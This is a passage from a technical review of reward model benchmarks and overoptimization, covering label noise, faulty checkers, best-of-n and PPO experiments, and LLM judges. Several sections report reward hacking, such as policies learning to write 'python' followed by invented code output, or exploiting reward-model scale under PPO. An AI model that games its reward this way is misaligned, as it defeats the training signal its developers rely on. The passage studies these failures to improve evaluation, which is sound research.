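Flipping labels at random is a convenient but unrealistic way to make a reward model worse. If people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, flipping 15% of the labels reduces A's share of wins in the training data to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.3, but A stays ahead. With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels would leave every ranking intact. Wrong rankings appear because the data are limited and the reward model partly fits the flipped pairs, and these mistakes follow no common pattern.

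Actual reward models make mistakes that follow a pattern. Some tested on RM-Bench favored elaborate formatting over correct content. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can learn to exploit such a pattern on every prompt.

Randomly flipped labels can still harm the policy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained a reward model with 30% of its labels flipped. The gold score fell late in PPO, and the policy's win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% with clean labels. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so a policy can exploit its mistakes even if they came from random noise in the labels. But the ten models in the main experiment by Wen and colleagues differ only in how much of this noise they were trained on. They share an architecture,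 prompts and responses, and probably many biases. When one of them is used as the gold reward model, any bias that all ten share is treated as part of true quality.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker could mark every answer. They introduced specific errors into the checker, trained with the faulty version and tracked true accuracy with the exact one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives the final accuracies for the word-triggered errors, compared with 85.6% for the exact checker.

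| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers or rejects 50% of right ones, at random | Mostly slower learning, with a similar end point |
| Rejects every right answer written in English | Slower learning, as the models found ways around the rule |
| Accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts near misses on one side only | Ends lower than with both sides |
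| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The near-miss results are the most relevant to benchmarks. The two-sided checker accepts every wrong answer that the one-sided checker accepts, plus others, so the one-sided checker would score at least as well on any fixed set of answers. Training with the one-sided checker nevertheless produced worse policies, probably because its errors all pushed the model in one direction, either toward answers that were too high or toward answers that were too low.

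The two trigger words led to different kinds of responses. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to do the arithmetic. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, according to the exact checker, of the responses that contain the trigger. In tests with three-word triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training and do no harm. The damage therefore depends on what the starting policy already tends to write, which a benchmark of other models' responses cannot measure.

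These errors were made by hand in a checker that gives only 0 or 1, and a reward model's graded scores may behave differently. But Gupta and Joshi, drawing on the wider literature, also conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. This helps explain some apparent contradictions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and lost only about two points when they reversed the test results for 30% of prompts. In mathematics, however, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and losses were measurable when 20 to 30% of labels were wrong.

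Plesner and colleagues reversed all the rewards for a prompt at once, which reverses the policy update. When 30% of updates are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction, at 40% of its normal strength. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive* were answers the model itself had given, so training reinforced mistakes it was already prone to. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the test results, the best validation reward was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. A 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871. Those are single runs, and the two verifiers differ in how often they err and in the kinds of errors they make. Tolerance also depends on the policy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models withstood up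 to 70% corrupted rewards in mathematics, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

### Simulations with existing reward models

If uniform label noise makes accuracy look more useful than it is, the correlation should be weaker among proxy reward models that different developers built in different ways. Two later studies support this.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* is the study closest to that of Wen and colleagues. It uses 13 existing reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times each, with RLOO. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, provides the gold reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the increase in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even though the study measured accuracy on the training prompts, which should favor a strong correlation. The researchers saw similar trends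 when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, used another gold model or other prompts, or replaced the gold score with a GPT judge. The policies and training algorithm also differ from those of Wen and colleagues, so the drop from 0.610 can't be attributed to the choice of reward models alone. But an appendix by Wen and colleagues also suggests that this choice matters. With best-of-n, accuracy predicted results much less well among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

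Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems. They measured how far each model's scores diverged from the true reward as best-of-n chose from up to 1,024 responses, then tested which benchmark design best predicted this divergence. Scores on RewardBench-style pairs, which set a human-written solution against one from a GPT-4 model without RLHF, explained 3% of the variation in divergence for one of the two policies. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written versions of them 407, so length could affect which solution a reward model preferred. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions and the wrong answers came from a random mixture of models, benchmark scores explained 82% of the variation. They explained between 18% and 68% when the wrong answers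 came from a single model.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that the source of the responses matters little. The reward models probably explain the difference. Ten closely related reward models are likely to have similar biases toward long or short answers, so a test in which length gives away the right answer raises or lowers all their scores together. Among 14 reward models with different origins, such a test partly ranks them by this bias.

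Kim and colleagues also checked the gold-reward method itself. Mathematics problems have known answers, so they could compare a good gold reward model with actual correctness. For that policy, 16 benchmark designs ranked in almost the same order under both standards, but the link consistently looked somewhat weaker with the gold model, at 72% compared with 82% for correctness.

### A gold reward with tastes of its own

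Creative writing has no answer key to check the gold model against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs and became the gold reward. The team used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

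Each judge then trained policies by online DPO, comparing two new stories from the current policy at every step. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge, though less accurate, produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. In five of those seven, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The two types of judge differed in training method as well as format, but the same pattern appeared among versions of one reasoning judge. It trained a better policy after 250 steps of its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3% accurate.

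The gold model is also a verdict-only judge from the Qwen3 family, which may have favored the verdict-only side. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two sides in two of the settings. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line. The gold model compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not penalize this repetition.

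## Experiments that raise the optimization pressure

After choosing an evaluator, a developer still has to decide how hard to optimize against it. An evaluator that reliably picks the better of two answers may choose badly from a thousand, because a larger sample contains more of the odd responses that it overrates. Researchers study this effect by increasing the optimization in small steps and measuring the gold reward as they go.

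### How far best-of-n moves a policy

They usually measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this needs no experiment. Take a response that outscores a share $u$ of everything the policy might write. Best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. When n is 4, the top response becomes four times as probable as before, and a middling one half as probable (4 × 0.5³). Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

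$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. At large n, generating ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats all reward models as being under the same pressure at a given n. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. It is exact only if the policy never writes the same response twice and no two responses tie in reward. For example, a policy that always answers "4" to a sum doesn't change, however large n is.

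Researchers can trace a best-of-n curve from one batch of responses. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* sorts 256 responses per prompt by score and calculates the probability that each would have the highest score in a random draw of n. For n = 4, the top response has a probability of 4/256, which is its chance of being in the draw.

### The first overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO with no KL penalty.

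Their appendix follows the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as a 12-million-parameter proxy picks from more and more answers.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

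At n = 10 the proxy finds the right answer, and at n = 100 it drops it for a tornado. (The gold model slightly prefers the pothole to the sponge, so it is no authority on riddles.) Single questions jump about like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward gained is close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

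In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or about 150 answers per prompt. It would return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well.

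Larger proxies had smaller values of β, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted proxies of every size. The logarithm is zero at d = 1, so the fitted curves all meet there and separate afterward. Taken literally, this means a proxy with 3 million parameters and one with 3 billion would give the same gain at 1 nat, and would differ only with further training. The formula fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, so the exact meeting point may mean little.

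More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would perform equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. The setup was favorable for a benchmark because the proxies shared one architecture and one source of labels, and the test pairs came from the policy itself.

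A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The proxy's own score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the peak. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n with up to 405 answers. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model scored those selections lowest.

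### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scale

Reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, while each PPO step builds on the previous one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of it.

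Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A result such as "this reward model is safe up to 6 nats" therefore applies only to the method it was measured on. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy score. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than the other method to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

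Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and made it more realistic by reversing 25% of the training labels. Their proxies reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs. The team ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, but the team calculated nats differently for PPO.

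They also trained sets of five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. Scoring each response by the lowest of the five scores stopped overoptimization in best-of-n, as did subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. With the noisy labels, combining the five proxies improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over the average single proxy. Much of the proxy error that best-of-n had exploited must therefore have been specific to one seed.

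Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The same two methods reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the gain. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were only noise

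The simplest model of an imperfect evaluator, which Wen and colleagues work through, is

$$\text{score} = \text{gold reward} + \text{noise}$$

where both parts follow a normal distribution and the noise is independent of quality. Let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of the gold reward and $\sigma_z$ that of the noise.

Take two random responses. The evaluator ranks them wrongly when the difference in noise has the opposite sign to the difference in gold reward and is larger. Now plot the two differences as a point on a plane, dividing each by its standard deviation. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The wrong rankings fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(\sigma_z/\sigma_g)$, so

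$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_g}$$

Wen and colleagues leave this as an integral and solve it numerically. When the two spreads are equal, the angle is 45 degrees and accuracy is 75%.

The gain from optimization follows from a standard result about normal distributions. Among responses with a given score, the average gold reward is the score times $\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_z^2)$, with both measured from their overall averages. When $\sigma_g = \sigma_z$, this factor is one half, so if selection raises the score by 2 points, the gold reward rises by 1 point on average.

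A reward model with 75% accuracy would deliver 71% of the gain from selecting by the gold reward itself. Noise gives its scores a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the gold reward, so the top score in a sample lies $\sqrt{2}$ times as far above average as the top gold reward does. Half of that rise in score is a rise in gold reward, and half of $\sqrt{2}$ is 0.71. The same calculation gives 31% for an accuracy of 60% and 95% for an accuracy of 90%.

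These shares are the same for every n. If noise were the only problem, the more accurate of two reward models would always give the better result. Gao and colleagues proved that more optimization can't lower the gold reward under these assumptions, but the gold reward did fall in their experiments. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any in that data.

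### Real pairs that leave the curve

Wen and colleagues compared the predicted curve with the best-of-n results from their ten reward models, and some pairs of gold model and proxy lay well off it. Even pairs with similar accuracy differed in how the gold reward changed as n rose toward 1,280. It hardly dropped when the gold model had been trained on clean labels, but fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies when the gold model had been trained with 15% of the labels flipped.

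A very rare flaw can cause such a fall without showing up in accuracy. Suppose one response in 1,000 is terrible, three standard deviations below average, but the reward model with 75% accuracy gives it the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, about six of the 2,985 pairs in a test the size of RewardBench, so accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points. Best-of-n is far more likely to find the flaw, because with 1,000 responses there is a 63% chance that at least one has it.

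The next table works this out in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain when selecting by gold reward | Gain with noise only | Gain with noise and the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

A developer would barely notice the flaw at n = 16, but at n = 1,000 the selected answers are worse than a random answer from the untouched policy. A second reward model with 70% accuracy and no such flaw would look worse on any benchmark and also at n = 16, where it would gain 1.04. At n = 1,000, however, it would gain 1.91.

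### A single number for the whole curve

The divergence that Kim and colleagues tried to predict from benchmark scores is a single figure for each reward model's best-of-n curve. To get it, they fitted the formula of Gao and colleagues to the results on 500 mathematics problems. If $f$ is the curve for selecting by the true reward and $g$ the curve for selecting by the reward model, their *degree of overoptimization* is

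$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ measures the distance from the starting policy and $k$ is the largest distance tested. A γ of 0 means that the reward model chooses as well as the true reward does. A γ of 1 usually means that it adds nothing. The name is a little misleading, because a reward model that chooses at random also gets a γ of about 1, though nothing has declined. In the pure-noise model with 75% accuracy, γ would be 0.29.

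Benchmark scores can badly mispredict policy quality, as they do for four of the 14 reward models. The policy is MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, and the true reward is whether the final answer is correct.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench-style pairs | Three right answers all ranked above three wrong ones | γ | Correct with best-of-64 | Correct after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 8.1% | 0.99 | 26.2% | 26.0% |
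| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 20.2% | 0.75 | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 31.3% | 0.60 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 34.1% | 0.46 | 52.8% | 30.2% |

When GPT-4o rewrote the short human solutions at greater length, the first model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2%, so it had probably been choosing the shorter text. It scored 8.1% on the harder test, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

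Kim and colleagues draw three recommendations for benchmark makers from 16 such designs. Right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness, each prompt should have several of both, and the answers should come from many different models, because rewriting one answer in several styles adds little variety. Scores on a test built on the RM-Bench recipe, with one right and one wrong answer each written in three styles, explained 41% of the variation in γ. Scores on a test with three right and three wrong answers from a range of models explained 89%. Both tests were scored by averaging over all nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer.

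Counting a prompt as passed only when all three right answers outscored all three wrong ones raised this to 94%. But the designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. The best predictors explained over 83% of the variation in those results, while a design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained only 74%. Kim and colleagues suggest that strict ranking suits best-of-n, while PPO depends more on a steady learning signal. They warn against designing a benchmark to match γ alone, since γ comes from one optimization method and would itself become a target.

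The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only nine or ten reward models went through PPO, depending on the policy. With either policy, the results span little more than four percentage points. The test has 500 problems, so sampling error alone is about two points. The difference between 74% and 83% could easily be due to chance.

The advice carried over only partly to other subjects, where Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models with best-of-16. Their design predicted programming results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, it had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the results, but the linear relation was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so a developer who followed it would have tended to pick worse reward models. However, GPT-4o-mini judged the safety results, and the team considers those judgments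 unstable.

Measuring γ directly requires no training run, but it takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, which is too many for a routine benchmark.

### Similar in best-of-n, different under PPO

Even a full best-of-n curve may not predict what happens in training. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same human preferences. One, a Bradley–Terry model, learned from the share of annotators who preferred each response. A second learned only which response the majority preferred. A third, the Gaussian model, predicted both an average score and how much opinions would vary around it.

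The team used each reward model to choose from up to 64 answers by a 1-billion-parameter policy and to train that policy with PPO. A 13-billion-parameter gold model scored the results on 500 new prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on the human preference half of PPE | Under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | No rapid decline |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | Rapid decline |
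| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | Rapid decline |

The three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n. Under PPO, the gold reward soon fell for the second and third, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploited errors in the reward models' scores. RewardBench had ranked the remaining model last. PPE had ranked it first, but with only three reward models, PPE's correct pick could be luck.

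The scale of the scores may have contributed. Learning from vote shares makes a reward model give similar scores to responses on which people disagree, whereas majority labels push the scores apart. Wider gaps make no difference to best-of-n, but they weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward in PPO, which here had a fixed coefficient of 0.02. In the Gaussian model, the data don't determine the scale, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. The two tests also differed in strength, since best-of-64 moves the policy only 3.2 nats and PPO can move it much further.

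Fang and colleagues fix the scale with *anchors*, two extra labels that record whether a response passes a low and a high quality threshold. Reward models with anchors scored 78.4 to 82.1% on RewardBench, beat the other three in best-of-n and stayed stable under PPO. But one of them scored only 58.2% on PPE, less than the plain model trained on vote shares. The anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so the extra supervision may explain as much of the improvement as the fixed scale does.

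## Best-of-n tests across many existing reward models

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores predict something useful comes from best-of-n sampling with existing reward models on ordinary tasks. A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so researchers don't need a gold reward model.

Malik and colleagues ran the largest such test. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that Ai2 had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests. The tests were GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (checkable instructions), and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). For each of 113 reward models, the team took the highest-scoring response to every prompt and graded those responses as if they were the policy's only answers. Across the reward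 models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on the seven tests.

Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with the results, probably because recognizing false statements helps with almost any task. The mathematics domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other tests. The Focus and Ties domains were less predictive than the rest, and none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those two domains cover.

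A weakly predictive domain can still raise a reward model's overall score. Malik and colleagues trained these two from the same starting model on different preference data:

| Training data | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Focus | Best-of-16 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's Tulu preferences | 60.0 | 70.3 | 59.8 | 53.6 |
| Skywork's preferences | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 | 50.0 |

The second model leads by 6.7 points, 5.7 of which come from Focus, but the first model chose better answers. The first model may also have had an advantage because its training data included responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

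### What best-of-n needs from an evaluator

Best-of-n performance should be the easiest for benchmark scores to predict. The policy doesn't change, so it can't learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, and only the top-ranked response counts. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, which isn't true of reinforcement learning. RewardBench 2 also resembles best-of-n in format, since picking the correct response out of four is a small version of picking the best out of 16.

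A small n also limits the harm from a verifier's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most n times the verifier's average rate of accepting them, compared with a verifier that accepts just as many right answers but no wrong ones. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points at n = 16, but at n = 1,000 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

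Overall agreement with reference scores is less useful for predicting how well a judge selects among responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the gain of perfect selection over random choice. Much of the agreement came from some prompts having better responses overall than others, which doesn't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

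Best-of-n therefore needs an evaluator that ranks responses to the same prompt well, especially near the top, and rarely gives ties. RewardBench 2 tests this more directly than an overall correlation, because it always compares responses to the same prompt. But its responses mostly come from different models and can differ more than samples from one policy. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart.

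Overall correlation can still be good enough for choosing between judges. Landesberg compared five judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by captured gain, which ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. The correlation was misleading mainly about how much a developer would gain.

### How much of the 0.87 comes from bad reward models

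Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models, including three that they deliberately degraded by swapping the better and worse responses in training data. One of the three scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below chance, and the responses it picks average 20.8% on the seven tests. Responses picked by the 14 models they did not degrade average between 48.0% and 56.4%.

Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three spoiled models. Among the remaining 14, a benchmark score ten points higher goes with a best-of-16 result about 2.4 points higher, and a typical model's result is almost two points off this trend. The benchmark is therefore useful for detecting broken reward models but gives only a rough ranking of working ones.

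The match in format may also matter less than it seems. For the same 14 reward models, scores on RM-Bench, which uses pairs, correlate at 0.81 with the best-of-16 results. With so few models, the difference from 0.65 could be due to chance, and RM-Bench's reuse of MATH problems could inflate its correlation.

All the responses came from one generator, which Malik and colleagues chose because it was weak. They also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these models got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing among the answers revealed little about the reward model. With these models, the results on different tests also stopped correlating. A weak generator is a sensible way to tell reward models apart, but a developer with a strong policy can't assume that the 0.87 applies. The experiment also doesn't cover stronger selection, since best-of-16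 moves a policy by at most 1.8 nats.

### Other generators and subjects

Smaller tests with other policies gave similar results, with exceptions. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger gains on programming and mathematics when they selected among answers from Tulu 2 13B. Wen and colleagues used existing reward models to choose among 32 responses from a Llama 3 model. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce better results on MT-Bench, but those with similar accuracy produced noticeably different results.

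Scores on a general benchmark can poorly predict results on specialized tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark of questions about ten cultures in ten languages. They used 20 reward models to select among 16 responses from each of several policies. CARB scores correlated strongly with results on three tests of cultural knowledge, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench, correlated only weakly. GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and graded two of the three tests, so part of CARB's stronger correlation may come from GPT-4o's preferences.

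In counseling, the specialized benchmark had little advantage over RewardBench 2. *PRMB* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.70 between its own scores and best-of-n results averaged over four policies, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It measures quality by textual similarity to a reference counselor's reply, which is a poor test of whether a reply would help a client.

Even benchmarks built to measure individual users' preferences predict best-of-n results poorly. The two older ones in *Personalized RewardBench* have a Spearman correlation of only 0.09 with those results. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the evaluator that was best at choosing among 16 answers to hard questions about images scored lowest in its group as a judge on a recent benchmark.

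### Judges that select, search and criticize

Language-model judges can do more during generation than pick a finished answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three uses of judges in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* with the JETTS benchmark. It covers ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, eight generators of similar sizes, and eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

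In *reranking*, the judge picks from ten responses. One is the greedy response, which the generator produces by always taking the most probable next word, and the other nine are random samples. The team measures the judge's *normalized helpfulness*:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here $p$ is average performance on the dataset, and the oracle always picks the best of the ten responses. If greedy responses are right 50% of the time, the oracle's picks are right 80% of the time and the judge's picks are right 55% of the time, then $h$ is 5/30, or 0.17. If $h$ is negative, the judge's picks are worse than the greedy responses, so the developer would do better without the judge.

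*Beam search* uses the judge while the answer is still incomplete. The generator writes ten first lines, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each in two ways. The judge's selection and the generator's continuation repeat until the answers are finished. The score is again $h$. In *refinement*, the judge criticizes an answer and the generator revises it, up to nine times. The score is the quality of the result divided by that of the greedy or reranked response, whichever is better, so a value below 1 means that the result was worse than that response.

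| Evaluator | Reranking | Beam search | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
| Reward model for single steps (7B) | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |
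| No benefit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

RewardBench and JETTS scores generally rise together, but RewardBench understates the value of a large judge. The two Skywork critics differ by only about four percentage points on RewardBench, but the larger one captures more than four times as much of the possible gain in reranking. A developer who relied on RewardBench might therefore choose the smaller, cheaper critic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy is partly due to style cues in RewardBench's pairs, which are weaker in JETTS because all ten responses come from the same generator.

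The judges helped most with instruction following, helped somewhat less with mathematics, and mostly did harm in programming. In mathematics, a judge about a tenth the size of the generator was on average worse than no judge. On GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat the much simpler method of taking the most common final answer among the ten.

Comparing the responses two at a time usually worked better than rating each from 1 to 5, because the judges gave too many top ratings, in some cases to all ten responses. But ten responses make 45 pairs, so comparing them all takes at least 4.5 times as many verdicts. In Landesberg's results, direct comparison raised GPT-5's captured gain from 21% to 61% when choosing between two responses, but it did worse than separate scores in a stricter best-of-4 test.

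Refinement failed with every judge the team tried. Over 100 of the revisions they read showed two recurring problems. Judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and they criticized the style of correct ones, which sometimes led the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A benchmark that records only which response a judge prefers can't measure the quality of its feedback.

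The negative result for programming no longer holds with newer judges. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) introduced a 20-billion-parameter judge that beat the 70-billion-parameter ones by large margins on two of the JETTS programming datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. The judge also came close to the oracle on MATH. *JURIST* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that chooses among programs written by DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. On problems where some of the programs passed and others failed, the judge chose correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for a random choice.

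### A tournament in place of training

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used selection as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, because properly testing whether its new judges would train better policies would have required several full GRPO runs. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt in Arena-Hard-v2, and a judge chose among them in a single-elimination tournament of pairwise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each tournament's winner with a reference response.

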